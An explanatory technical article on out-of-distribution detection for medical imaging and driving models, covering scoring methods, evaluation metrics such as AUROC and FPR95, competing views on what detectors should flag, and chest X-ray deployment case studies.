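# How out-of-distribution detection performs on real medical images and real roads

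## What these detectors do and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution are called in-distribution. A detector runs alongside the model, computes a number for each input (the OOD score), and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. In a hospital, a flag might send the scan to a radiologist without the model's reading attached. In a car, it might trigger braking or a handover to the driver.

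Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They were worried about silent failure, in which a model gives a wrong output with high confidence and no warning. Most detection rates published since then come from collections of small photographs, and they may not hold for hospital scans and street scenes. To judge whether they do, readers need to know what the rates measure.

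### Why a classifier always gives an answer

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels. Its designers make what the field calls a closed-set assumption: every image the model will ever meet belongs to a class on the list. For each label $k$ the network computes a number called a logit, $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}}$$

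These probabilities sum to one for any image. If the list of classes is "pneumonia, effusion, healthy", the network will divide 100% among those three even for a patient with a different disease or an X-ray of a knee, because the list has no "none of these" option.

The network rarely divides the 100% evenly among the labels, even when the image is strange. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that the exponential function grows so fast that a modest lead among the logits becomes a large lead among the probabilities. For example, logits of 6, 2 and 1 give the first label 97.6%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

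Road-scene models have the same problem at every pixel. A segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, a common collection of street images, sorts each pixel into one of 19 classes, so it has to label lost cargo in the lane as one of the 19. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* that models often give such wrong labels with high confidence. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* that a model may also ignore the unknown object.

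### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Under covariate shift, the images look different but the same labels still apply. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) writes this as $P_{tr}(x)\neq P_{te}(x)$ with $P_{tr}(y\mid x)=P_{te}(y\mid x)$, where "tr" stands for training and "te" for test. A medical example is a low-contrast chest X-ray showing a lung opacity, given to a model trained on lung opacities in X-rays of normal contrast. A driving example is a night image from a city where the training images were taken by day. The label "car" still applies, though *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) notes that one would expect the system to perform worse on cars at night.

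Under semantic shift, the image shows something for which the model has no label. Formally, the training and test classes do not overlap, $Y_{tr}\cap Y_{te}=\emptyset$. A medical example is a rare disease missing from the label list. For driving, Li and colleagues give the example of a kangaroo in front of a car whose model has labels only for the usual objects of city streets. The two shifts can occur together, as with a kangaroo at night.

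The two kinds of shift call for different responses. When an image belongs to a new class, every answer the model can give is wrong, so *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that it should make no prediction. With a new scanner or darker light, the model may well be right, which is one reason some researchers would rather have detectors look for errors than for unfamiliarity. The right response can also differ within one kind of shift. For a model trained on sharp images of adults, a blurred X-ray and a child's X-ray are both covariate shifts, but a hospital would hardly treat them alike. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes this point in general terms.

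Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data more than far-OOD inputs do, though there is no agreed measurement that separates the two. For a chest X-ray model, an X-ray showing a disease the model has no label for is near-OOD, because nearly everything else in the image is ordinary, while a slice from a chest CT scan is far-OOD. For a driving model, an unfamiliar three-wheeled delivery vehicle in ordinary traffic would be near-OOD, and a photograph of a living room would be far-OOD.

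Papers define OOD detection differently, which makes them harder to compare. Li and colleagues and Shoeb and colleagues use the term only for detecting new classes. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, also count covariate shift and add a third category, contextual shift, for images of the wrong type or the wrong body part. They put the CT slice in this category. Contextual shift usually comes from a human mistake or an attack, and they would reject such inputs outright. They note that the literature also uses "far OOD", "near OOD" and "domain shift" for the categories they distinguish.

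### Six ways to compute a score

In all the formulas below, a larger value means a more unusual image. Each score applies to a single image, unlike tests for change across a stream of images.

The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. With the sign reversed it reads

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=-\max_k\,p(y=k\mid x)$$

It assumes only that the model is more confident on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. A classifier with 75% confidence in its answers on nonsense images can still serve as a detector if its confidence on familiar images is 95%.

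Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from something the softmax removes. Add 10 to every logit in the earlier example, giving 16, 12 and 11, and the probabilities do not move at all. The energy score keeps the difference:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=-T\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a scaling constant. At $T=1$, the smaller logits give an energy of about −6.0 and the larger ones about −16.0. The score is based on the assumption that training lowers energy on familiar images and leaves it higher on others. Liu and colleagues show that at $T=1$ the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. On familiar images the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two partly cancel. In one pair of real images, a familiar one and a photograph of a house number, the maximum softmax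 probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Other scores use the network's features, the list of numbers (512 of them in one common network) that it computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. They then measure the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

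$$s_{\text{Mahal}}(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of the image. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a step count for less in a direction in which familiar images already vary a lot. The assumption is a strong one: that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard statistical test for normality on such features, and every class failed it. In medicine, Hong and colleagues report a common pattern across the studies they reviewed, in which the Mahalanobis score does very well on contextual shift and poorly on new diseases.

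Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian clouds. They scale each feature vector to length one, store those of the training images, and take the distance from the new image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among them:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2,\qquad z=\frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2}$$

This method assumes only that unfamiliar images are far from the stored ones. Sun and colleagues found that distance without the scaling did not work well on the features of an ordinary classifier.

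Disagreement within an ensemble needs several networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train $M$ of them (five by default) on the same data from different random starting points. They define disagreement as

$$s_{\text{ens}}(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_m(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,\bar p(y\mid x)\big)$$

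where $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The assumption is that the networks agree where training data was plentiful and drift apart where it was thin. When the three authors trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and showed it letters, agreement was highest on the letter I, which looks like a 1. That is near-OOD in miniature: five networks can be wrong together.

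Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. For an image of $n$ pixel values $x_j$, rebuilt as $\hat x_j$,

$$s_{\text{rec}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat x_j)^2$$

Using reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar images assumes that a network trained only on familiar images reconstructs those better than anything else. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this assumption can fail completely. In the simplest case, a linear autoencoder with a code of length $d$ projects each centred input onto a flat $d$-dimensional surface whose directions are the columns of a matrix $V$. Any point already on the surface can be written $a=cV^{\top}$, and because $V^{\top}V$ is the identity matrix, $aVV^{\top}=a$. The error is therefore zero however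 large $c$ becomes, and so however far $a$ lies from every training image. For example, if all the training points sit on a short stretch of a diagonal line, a point far beyond them on the same line is still reconstructed perfectly. Bouman and Heskes found the same behaviour in non-linear autoencoders, on both tabular data and real images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for reinforcement learning, warns for a similar reason against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality.

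The scores also differ in how much computation and storage they need. Softmax and energy scores can be computed from any trained classifier's outputs. The Mahalanobis score needs one pass over the training data, and the nearest-neighbour score also needs the stored features. An ensemble of $M$ models takes $M$ times as much training. An autoencoder is a separate model, unconnected to the classifier, so it can flag an image that the classifier would have handled well.

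### AUROC and FPR95

The most common summary of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area is the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

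A set of 1,000 images, 10 of them OOD, contains 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of one OOD and one ordinary image. An AUROC of 0.95 means that the detector ranks 9,405 of these pairs correctly. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it can be high even when the classifier is confident about OOD images. In one experiment by Hendrycks and Gimpel, a classifier of everyday objects was on average 72% confident about photographs of scenes that fitted none of its classes, and the AUROC was still 0.95.

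A detector needs a threshold to run, but AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular one. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Authors disagree about which class is "positive". Lee, Liu, Sun and their colleagues all treat in-distribution as positive, so the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images and FPR95 is the share of OOD images it also accepts. Shoeb and colleagues, writing on road obstacles, treat OOD as positive, so their threshold catches 95% of OOD pixels and FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged as OOD.

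An FPR95 of 20% therefore describes two quite different detectors. For the same 1,000 images:

| | In-distribution is positive | OOD is positive |
|---|---|---|
| OOD images caught, of 10 | 8 | 9.5 on average |
| Ordinary images flagged, of 990 | about 50 | 198 |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | about 14% | about 5% |

About one flag in seven is real in the left column, and about one in 22 in the right column. A radiologist who gets 21 false alarms for each real one will soon stop looking at the alarms.

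Precision is low here mostly because only 1% of the images are OOD (the base rate). On a test set with 500 images of each kind, the same detectors would have a precision of about 94% in the left column and 83% in the right, with the same FPR95 and AUROC. Laboratory test sets are often closer to this even split than to 1% OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other, and also reported the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches. With OOD as the positive class, a detector that guesses at random has an area under this curve of roughly the base rate, 0.01 in the example. Shoeb and colleagues prefer this measure for road images, where OOD pixels are few.

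The conventions also require different data. Before deployment, an engineer can use ordinary images alone to set a threshold that accepts 95% of them. Setting a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs requires a sample of OOD inputs, and the ones the detector will receive in use are not yet available.

AUROC and FPR95 can also rank detectors differently, so reporting only one can affect which detector looks better. Liu and colleagues tested a classifier of everyday objects against close-up photographs of textures. Switching from the softmax score to the energy score improved FPR95 from 59% to 53% but worsened AUROC from 0.885 to 0.852.

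### The standard laboratory test

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern for testing these detectors. Researchers train a classifier on one public dataset and hold back some of its images as the familiar test set. They then label every image in a second dataset, which has other classes, as OOD and measure how well the detector's score separates the two sets. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary data, and reusing existing datasets made evaluation much easier.

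The in-distribution dataset is usually CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The OOD images typically come from SVHN (house numbers), Textures, and several scene collections, such as Places365 and LSUN. Liu and colleagues reduced the average FPR95 over six such OOD sets from 51% with softmax to 33% with energy. They treated in-distribution as the positive class, so the detector still accepted about a third of the OOD images as in-distribution.

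However, two datasets differ in more than their classes. Different people collected them with different cameras, then cropped, shrank and compressed the pictures differently. A detector can respond to any of these differences, which are called covariate shift. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detects covariate shift almost perfectly, and that leading detectors relied mostly on it although they were built to find new classes. Their performance dropped markedly on near-OOD images, especially when the test also included familiar classes in an altered style.

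Suppose a team trains on X-rays from hospital A and uses X-rays of patients with a rare disease at hospital B as the OOD set. A detector that responds only to hospital B's scanner would get an excellent AUROC, but it would miss every case of the rare disease at hospital A and flag every healthy patient at hospital B.

A detector's FPR95 can vary more with the OOD dataset than with the detection method. In tests by Sun and colleagues on one CIFAR-10 network, the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score ranged from 6% on the easiest of five OOD datasets to 84% on Places365. The averages of the six scores they compared on that network differed far less, from 29% to 58%. Their own best detector averaged 11% over the five datasets, but its FPR95 was 39% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs have the same format as CIFAR-10's but show other classes.

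Some test sets try to remove visual differences that give away which images are out-of-distribution. *ImageNet-OOD* uses images chosen to keep covariate shift small and leave only the new classes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead split a single dataset, with dogs as the known class and everything else as unknown. Driving datasets have a similar problem when obstacles are pasted into the images. Shoeb and colleagues left one well-known set of road images out of their comparison because its obstacles were cut out of unrelated datasets, and many detectors had trained on images made in much the same way. Those detectors may have learned to recognize signs of pasting. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* criticizes common benchmarks for not specifying the type of shift they aim to capture or how it relates to any real situation.

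## Four views on what a detector should do in use

In a benchmark, researchers choose which images count as OOD. A hospital or carmaker has to decide what a detector's flag should mean and what should happen after one, and researchers disagree about this. Some want a model to refuse any input unlike its training data. Others want a warning only when the model's answer is wrong. Statisticians who monitor medical devices prefer to compare large groups of images, and many roboticists ask whether the whole machine stays safe when the detector misses something. An engineer might hold parts of all four views, but they lead to different detectors and tests.

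### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) want models to "provide predictions only within their scope of expertise and abstain otherwise". Their example is a model that sorts lung cancers into two common subtypes and then receives a slide of a rare disease, for which it has no label.

This view is attractive because nobody has to foresee what will go wrong. Kahya and colleagues build their detector from in-distribution data alone, because no developer could collect every kind of strange slide in advance. Another reason for this view is that developers measure accuracy on images of a certain kind, and the figure is not evidence of accuracy on images of a different kind. Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues write in *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025)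 that a common strategy in driving is to detect OOD situations on the road and then bring the vehicle into a safe state.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a stricter version for aircraft that use a camera to land. It defines the model's scope by the model's own workings rather than by the training set. A monitor checks inside the network for the features that its position estimate is known to depend on. If they are absent, the system should discard the estimate, even if the picture looks normal and the network is confident.

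### Flagging errors, familiar or not

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, think that the field has been working on a proxy. What matters for safety is whether the answer is wrong, and researchers took up unfamiliarity in the belief that a network knows whatever its training data contained. For a model $f$ and a correct answer $\Omega(x)$, they define the model's scope as

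$$D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

An ideal monitor flags every input outside $D_f$, the set of inputs that network $f$ handles correctly, and none inside it. This is called out-of-model-scope detection, and it amounts to failure detection. The scope is specific to one network. Another network trained on the same images will make different mistakes, so it needs a different monitor.

This definition avoids having to decide where the training distribution ends, which the rejection view doesn't fully settle. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs step by step. Their classifier was right on 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. The images at factor two are visibly different, but the classifier still gets four in five of them right, so it is unclear whether they should count as OOD. An error-based definition only requires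 checking whether each prediction is right.

They then tested how safe a system would be with a *perfect* OOD detector, which they could simulate because they knew which dataset each image came from. They used 27 OOD sets and two networks. When the OOD images belonged to new classes, the perfect detector typically still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors (median recall was below 0.93), all of them on familiar images. With blurred, brightened or pixelated images, recall was lower still, and the classifier had labelled many of the rejected images correctly.

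The 0.93 depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 7.5% of familiar images, and the test contains equal numbers of familiar and new-class images. A perfect OOD detector then catches $1/1.075$, or 93%, of all errors. If only 1% of images belong to new classes, 1,000 images produce 10 errors on new-class images and about 74 on familiar ones, and the same detector catches 12% of all errors. Guérin and colleagues used small photographs in their experiments, so their percentages are weak evidence about hospitals. The arithmetic applies anywhere, though, and in ordinary use it makes a stronger case for watching for errors than their results do.

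The choice of aim also affects which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that the ranking for finding OOD images differed from the ranking for finding errors. One monitor, which flags any image whose features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, was clearly the most cautious at catching errors, but this was not apparent from its OOD results. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, also judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the input came from.

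*Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?* (Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava, 2024) argues that a detector should always flag tissue for which the model has no label (semantic shift), but when only the appearance has changed (covariate shift), it should flag only the cases the model gets wrong. The paper discusses an earlier study that counted colorectal tissue in prostate biopsies as OOD. Such tissue can turn up there because the two organs are neighbours, and it need not change the diagnosis. It sometimes does affect treatment, and then a flag is justified. Whether a shift counts as covariate or semantic can therefore depend on a clinical judgement.

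The weakness of the error view is that the monitor has to predict which answers are wrong without access to the right ones. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure detection in medical image classification*, tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none of the advanced scores consistently beat the plain softmax score. They conclude that failure detection is "far from being solved".

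### The new scanner in numbers

The two aims can differ widely, as a made-up example shows. A hospital's model reads 1,000 scans, including 100 from a new scanner. It reads those 100 almost as well as scans from the old scanners. A perfect novelty detector flags all 100 and nothing else.

| | Scans | Model errors | Scans flagged | Errors caught | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | 100 | 4 | 100 | 4 | 96 |
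| Familiar scanners | 900 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 31 | 100 | 4 | 96 |

The detector has an AUROC of 1 for novelty, but the 100 scans it flags include only 4 of the 31 errors. Picking 100 scans at random would catch 3.1 on average. A radiologist has to read all 100 flagged scans to correct those four errors, whereas with a perfect error detector, 31 readings would correct all 31. The hospital also loses most of the benefit of having a model that works on the new scanner.

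Supporters of rejection can fairly reply that, for semantic shift, the two aims coincide except for errors on familiar scans. If the 100 scans from the new scanner instead showed a disease that is not on the model's list, the model would get all 100 wrong. Together with the 27 errors on familiar scans, that would make 127 errors, and the novelty detector would catch 100 of them with no needless alarms. Guérin and colleagues accept this point. In their experiments with new classes, every image that the perfect OOD detector rejected was an error.

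Another reply is that the hospital can't know that the model makes four errors on the new scanner, as in the table, until someone has read and labelled those scans. If accuracy had instead fallen to 37.9%, as it did on the brightest CIFAR-10 photographs, the model would have made 62 errors on the 100 scans. Flagging them all would catch 62 of 89 errors with 38 needless alarms, which many hospitals would accept. Rejecting everything from a new scanner until somebody has checked it is sensible for the first week but wasteful if it continues for a year.

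Agreement that a detector should flag new diseases doesn't show that it can. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its own classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the two animals' features almost completely overlapped. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. A model trained to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs could have the same difficulty with a third disease that resembles pneumonia.

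### Generalising and rejecting pull in opposite directions

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is supposed to react to changes in lighting, stain or scanner, even though a good model gives the same answer despite them. Oh and colleagues write that flagging every covariate shift "conflicts with generalization". For example, if engineers have made a pathology model robust to staining, a detector that rejects every slide with an unusual stain undoes their work.

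The conflict is greatest when the detector uses the model's own outputs. Li, Lu and colleagues note that network designers try to make predictions insensitive to harmless changes in an image. Convolutional networks, for example, respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears, and training on altered copies of images makes them less sensitive to other changes too. The better this works, the harder it is to tell from the predictions whether the image has changed.

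Training a model to be a better detector can also make it a worse classifier. In a method known as outlier exposure, the developer adds a set of outlier images to the training and teaches the network to spread its confidence evenly over them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss $\ell$ on labelled images. The second pulls the prediction for each outlier $x'$ towards $u$, which gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with and without the second term. Adding it improved detection on most sets of new classes, but it also made the network's predictions too uncertain on other images. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance, and it also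 fell on ordinary test images.

This result comes from one small network and one set of outliers, so the loss in accuracy may differ elsewhere. A detector that doesn't change the classifier's weights, such as a nearest-neighbour search over stored features, doesn't reduce its accuracy. It can only do harm by rejecting correct answers, and the hospital can limit this by adjusting the threshold or by sending flagged scans to a radiologist along with the model's answer.

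### Watching the population

Both aims so far concern one image at a time. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) describes a change that a detector that checks each image separately could not find. A company validates an eye-screening model on photographs of mixed quality from many clinics. The model is then used mostly in clinics with poorer cameras. Each new photograph resembles some in the validation set, so none is unusual, but the proportion of poor-quality photographs is higher.

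About 40% of the training photographs had the lowest of three quality grades, "adequate". The model graded diabetic eye disease correctly in 86.8% of all test photographs and in 84.5% of the adequate ones. If it were moved to clinics that produce only adequate photographs, it would therefore make about 23 more errors per 1,000 photographs. A perfect novelty detector would flag none of these photographs, because the training data included many like them.

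A group of images can reveal what one image can't, because averaging removes noise. Suppose that after a change at the hospital some score rises on average by $\delta$ standard deviations. With $n$ images from before and $n$ from after, the gap between the two averages, measured in standard errors, is about

$$z=\delta\sqrt{n/2}$$

If $\delta=0.1$ and the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUROC for a single pair of images is 0.53, which is close to useless. With 10 images on each side, $z$ is 0.2, and the change can't be distinguished from chance. With 2,000 on each side, $z$ is 3.2, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than twice in a thousand comparisons.

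Koch, Schürch and colleagues used a more flexible version of this idea. They trained a network to tell validation images from deployment images, then checked whether it did better than chance on images held back from training. The test detected the shift to adequate photographs 16% of the time with 10 images from each group, and every time with 100. It needs no diagnoses for the new images, which suits manufacturers because European rules require them to keep monitoring a device after approval. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) examines the same use in a later simulation study.

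Hospitals can also borrow control charts from factories, as *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends. These charts plot a summary number over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. The designers choose how many false alarms to tolerate, then try to detect real changes as early as possible. After an alarm, the hospital looks for the cause with the model's developer, the clinicians and the IT staff. Ideally the plotted number would be the model's accuracy, but *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, warns that the correct diagnoses may arrive late, so monitoring has to rely on indirect signs such as a change in predicted risks. It adds that a stable overall average can hide a decline in one group of patients.

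Population monitoring can't help the patient whose scan is on the screen. In the eye-screening example, about two extra wrong grades would occur in the first 100 photographs, before the test would reliably react, and more would follow while the developers collected new training photographs.

### Planning for missed detections

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, start from the fact that a robot always has to act. A delivery drone in mid-air can't simply stop, the way a pathology model can decline to answer. They call checking the model's inputs an important but insufficient first step, and they would judge a monitor by what happens to the drone.

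The same mistake can be harmless or fatal, depending on the situation. If a drone's camera network overlooks an unfamiliar species of bird far away, probably nothing happens, but if it overlooks a nearby tree, the drone could crash. AUROC counts the two misses equally. It also ignores time, although a robot's inputs come in long runs of similar images. A car usually meets one kind of weather on a trip, for example, while its training images came from many trips in shuffled order. One missed frame may do no harm if the next frame corrects it, but at high speed a single miss may be enough to cause a collision.

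The response to a flag can be dangerous too. Landing is an obvious fallback for a drone, but it could come down on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues therefore want engineers to design the monitor, the decision-making and the fallback together. Other parts of the machine can help the monitor, such as a second type of sensor. A household robot could compare the grip that its neural network proposes with one from an older, non-learned method. A drone can also avoid trouble by flying gently where its designers have little data. Aviation formalizes this by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system may run. The equivalent layers in a hospital would be a list of approved scanners and a radiologist who reads the doubtful cases.

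Layers work best when they fail independently. If a camera-based detector misses 30% of obstacles and a lidar misses 10%, together they would miss only 3% if their misses are independent. Thick fog can affect both at once, making the combined miss rate much higher. The paper by Sinha and colleagues is a research agenda and reports no experiments. They acknowledge that work on certifying monitors and fallbacks together in a complex robot has barely begun. Their position is also difficult to test, because any detector failure is compatible with it, since another layer was supposed to help. Supporting it would require accident and intervention rates for complete systems.

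### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement would shrink if we knew certain facts, such as whether detectors notice the subtle changes that occur naturally. Guérin and colleagues produced their covariate shifts with software, and so did Oh and colleagues. A real change of scanner may alter images less than a threefold increase in brightness does, or it may leave a mark on every image. If detectors can't find the change in single images, rejection fails for covariate shift and population tests become more important.

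It matters just as much whether the changes that detectors do notice cause harm. Koch, Schürch and colleagues found examples of both harmful and harmless changes. On tissue slides, a tumour detector trained on a mixture of five hospitals was right on 92.6% of image patches from the hospital where it did best and 75.9% from the one where it did worst, so an alarm about a move to the worst one would be useful. In the eye photographs, their test also detected a shift to female patients only, every time once it had 500 images from each group. But the model was slightly more accurate on women (87.9%) than on all patients together, so that alarm would have been statistically correct but of no use to patients.

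For vehicles, the open question is whether a detector can find unknown objects and odd scenes without constant false alarms. Ronecker and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, using robots on the road and familiar things in the wrong place, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard. Their best method found 44% of the anomalies and raised a false alarm in 17% of normal frames. At ten frames a second, that is one or two every second, too many for a car to brake for each one. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, raised false alarms in only 3% of normal frames but found 33% of the anomalies. The simulated images may have made the task harder for both. The researchers' own method also had only a small collection of normal scenes to compare each frame with.

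Foundation models might change all of these answers, because a network trained on very broad data may already have features for diseases and objects that a specialised model never learned. Kahya and colleagues built their pathology detector on such models and report that it outperformed 40 other methods in tests on more than 14,700 slides. Li, Lu and colleagues are less hopeful. They gave a simple classifier the features of a very large pretrained network and examples of both familiar and new classes, which no real detector would have. In their hardest comparison, its AUROC was still below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The best practical detector did worse, mainly because it couldn't identify which of the many features mattered. Ronecker and colleagues saw something similar on their simulated roads. When a Cybertruck carried traffic lights, one of their detectors marked the Cybertruck, which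 was missing from its collection of normal scenes, but not the lights.

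## Change of hospital or scanner in chest radiography

A model that reads chest X-rays can lose much of its accuracy when it moves to another hospital. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) documents in detail a case at Phu Tho General Hospital, a provincial hospital in Vietnam. The researchers trained a system on X-rays from other Vietnamese hospitals and ran it unchanged at Phu Tho for the last two months of 2020. They then compared its classifications of normal or abnormal with the radiologists' reports on 6,285 examinations.

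The system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.831 on the developers' own validation images to 0.653. The system missed 31% of the abnormal X-rays (about 550) and raised a false alarm on 16% of the normal ones (about 730).

Part of this fall has nothing to do with how the images look. In the training set 48.4% of the X-rays were abnormal, against 27.9% at Phu Tho, and F1 depends on that share. For recall $r$, false alarm rate $a$ and abnormal share $\pi$,

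$$F_1=\frac{2\pi r}{\pi(1+r)+(1-\pi)a}$$

The Phu Tho error rates give 0.653 at $\pi=0.279$ but 0.74 at $\pi=0.484$. If the validation images had the same share of abnormal cases as the training set, the change in that share explains nearly half of the fall. No detector that processes X-rays one at a time could detect that change, though a test on a batch might.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from differences in scanners, protocols and diseases, and from clinical information that radiologists had and the system lacked. They did not test these explanations. They noticed that many of the missed cases were rib or collarbone fractures, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training examples. Fractures were therefore a very rare class for this model rather than a new one, and it is unclear whether a novelty detector should flag them.

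The system already checked its inputs with a small network that admitted only frontal X-rays taken from back to front. The network, built to reject side views and images of other body parts, had an F1 score of 0.980 in validation. A properly taken frontal X-ray of a patient with a broken rib correctly passes such a check.

### Hospitals leave a mark on their images

Researchers knew before Phu Tho that a chest X-ray model can do worse at a new hospital. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai X-rays had an AUROC for pneumonia of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients. A model trained on NIH X-rays had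 an AUROC of 0.750 at NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Neither model did significantly worse in Indiana, but the Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a sizeable drop.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The markers that show left and right on the film provided some of the evidence, but many other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

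So the image contains the information a detector would need, but this network was trained on thousands of labelled examples from each hospital. An OOD detector normally has images only from the training hospitals, so it has to notice a mark it has never seen.

### Wrong body parts and wrong views

Staff enter the tags that describe each X-ray and sometimes get them wrong, so a knee X-ray can be sent to a lung model. This should be an easy case to detect. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023) tested a well-known chest classifier on three collections of X-rays of hands, arms and other body parts in *Out-of-distribution detection with in-distribution voting*. Without a detector, the classifier reported lung disease in all three collections.

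Their remedy is a form of outlier exposure. The classifier gives a separate probability for each of 14 findings and for "no finding". They add 3,088 images that are not chest X-rays to the training data and train the network to give these images a low probability for all 15 labels. In use, an image counts as a chest X-ray if at least one of the 15 probabilities exceeds its own threshold. A healthy chest X-ray passes because its "no finding" probability exceeds the threshold for that label.

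Wollek and colleagues' method reached an average AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.982 for the Mahalanobis score. The energy score reached 0.724, which is poor for a task as easy as distinguishing a hand from a chest. Wollek and colleagues think a classifier trained only on chest X-rays learns outputs that are meaningful only when the image shows a chest, so scores based on those outputs contain little information for detecting other images.

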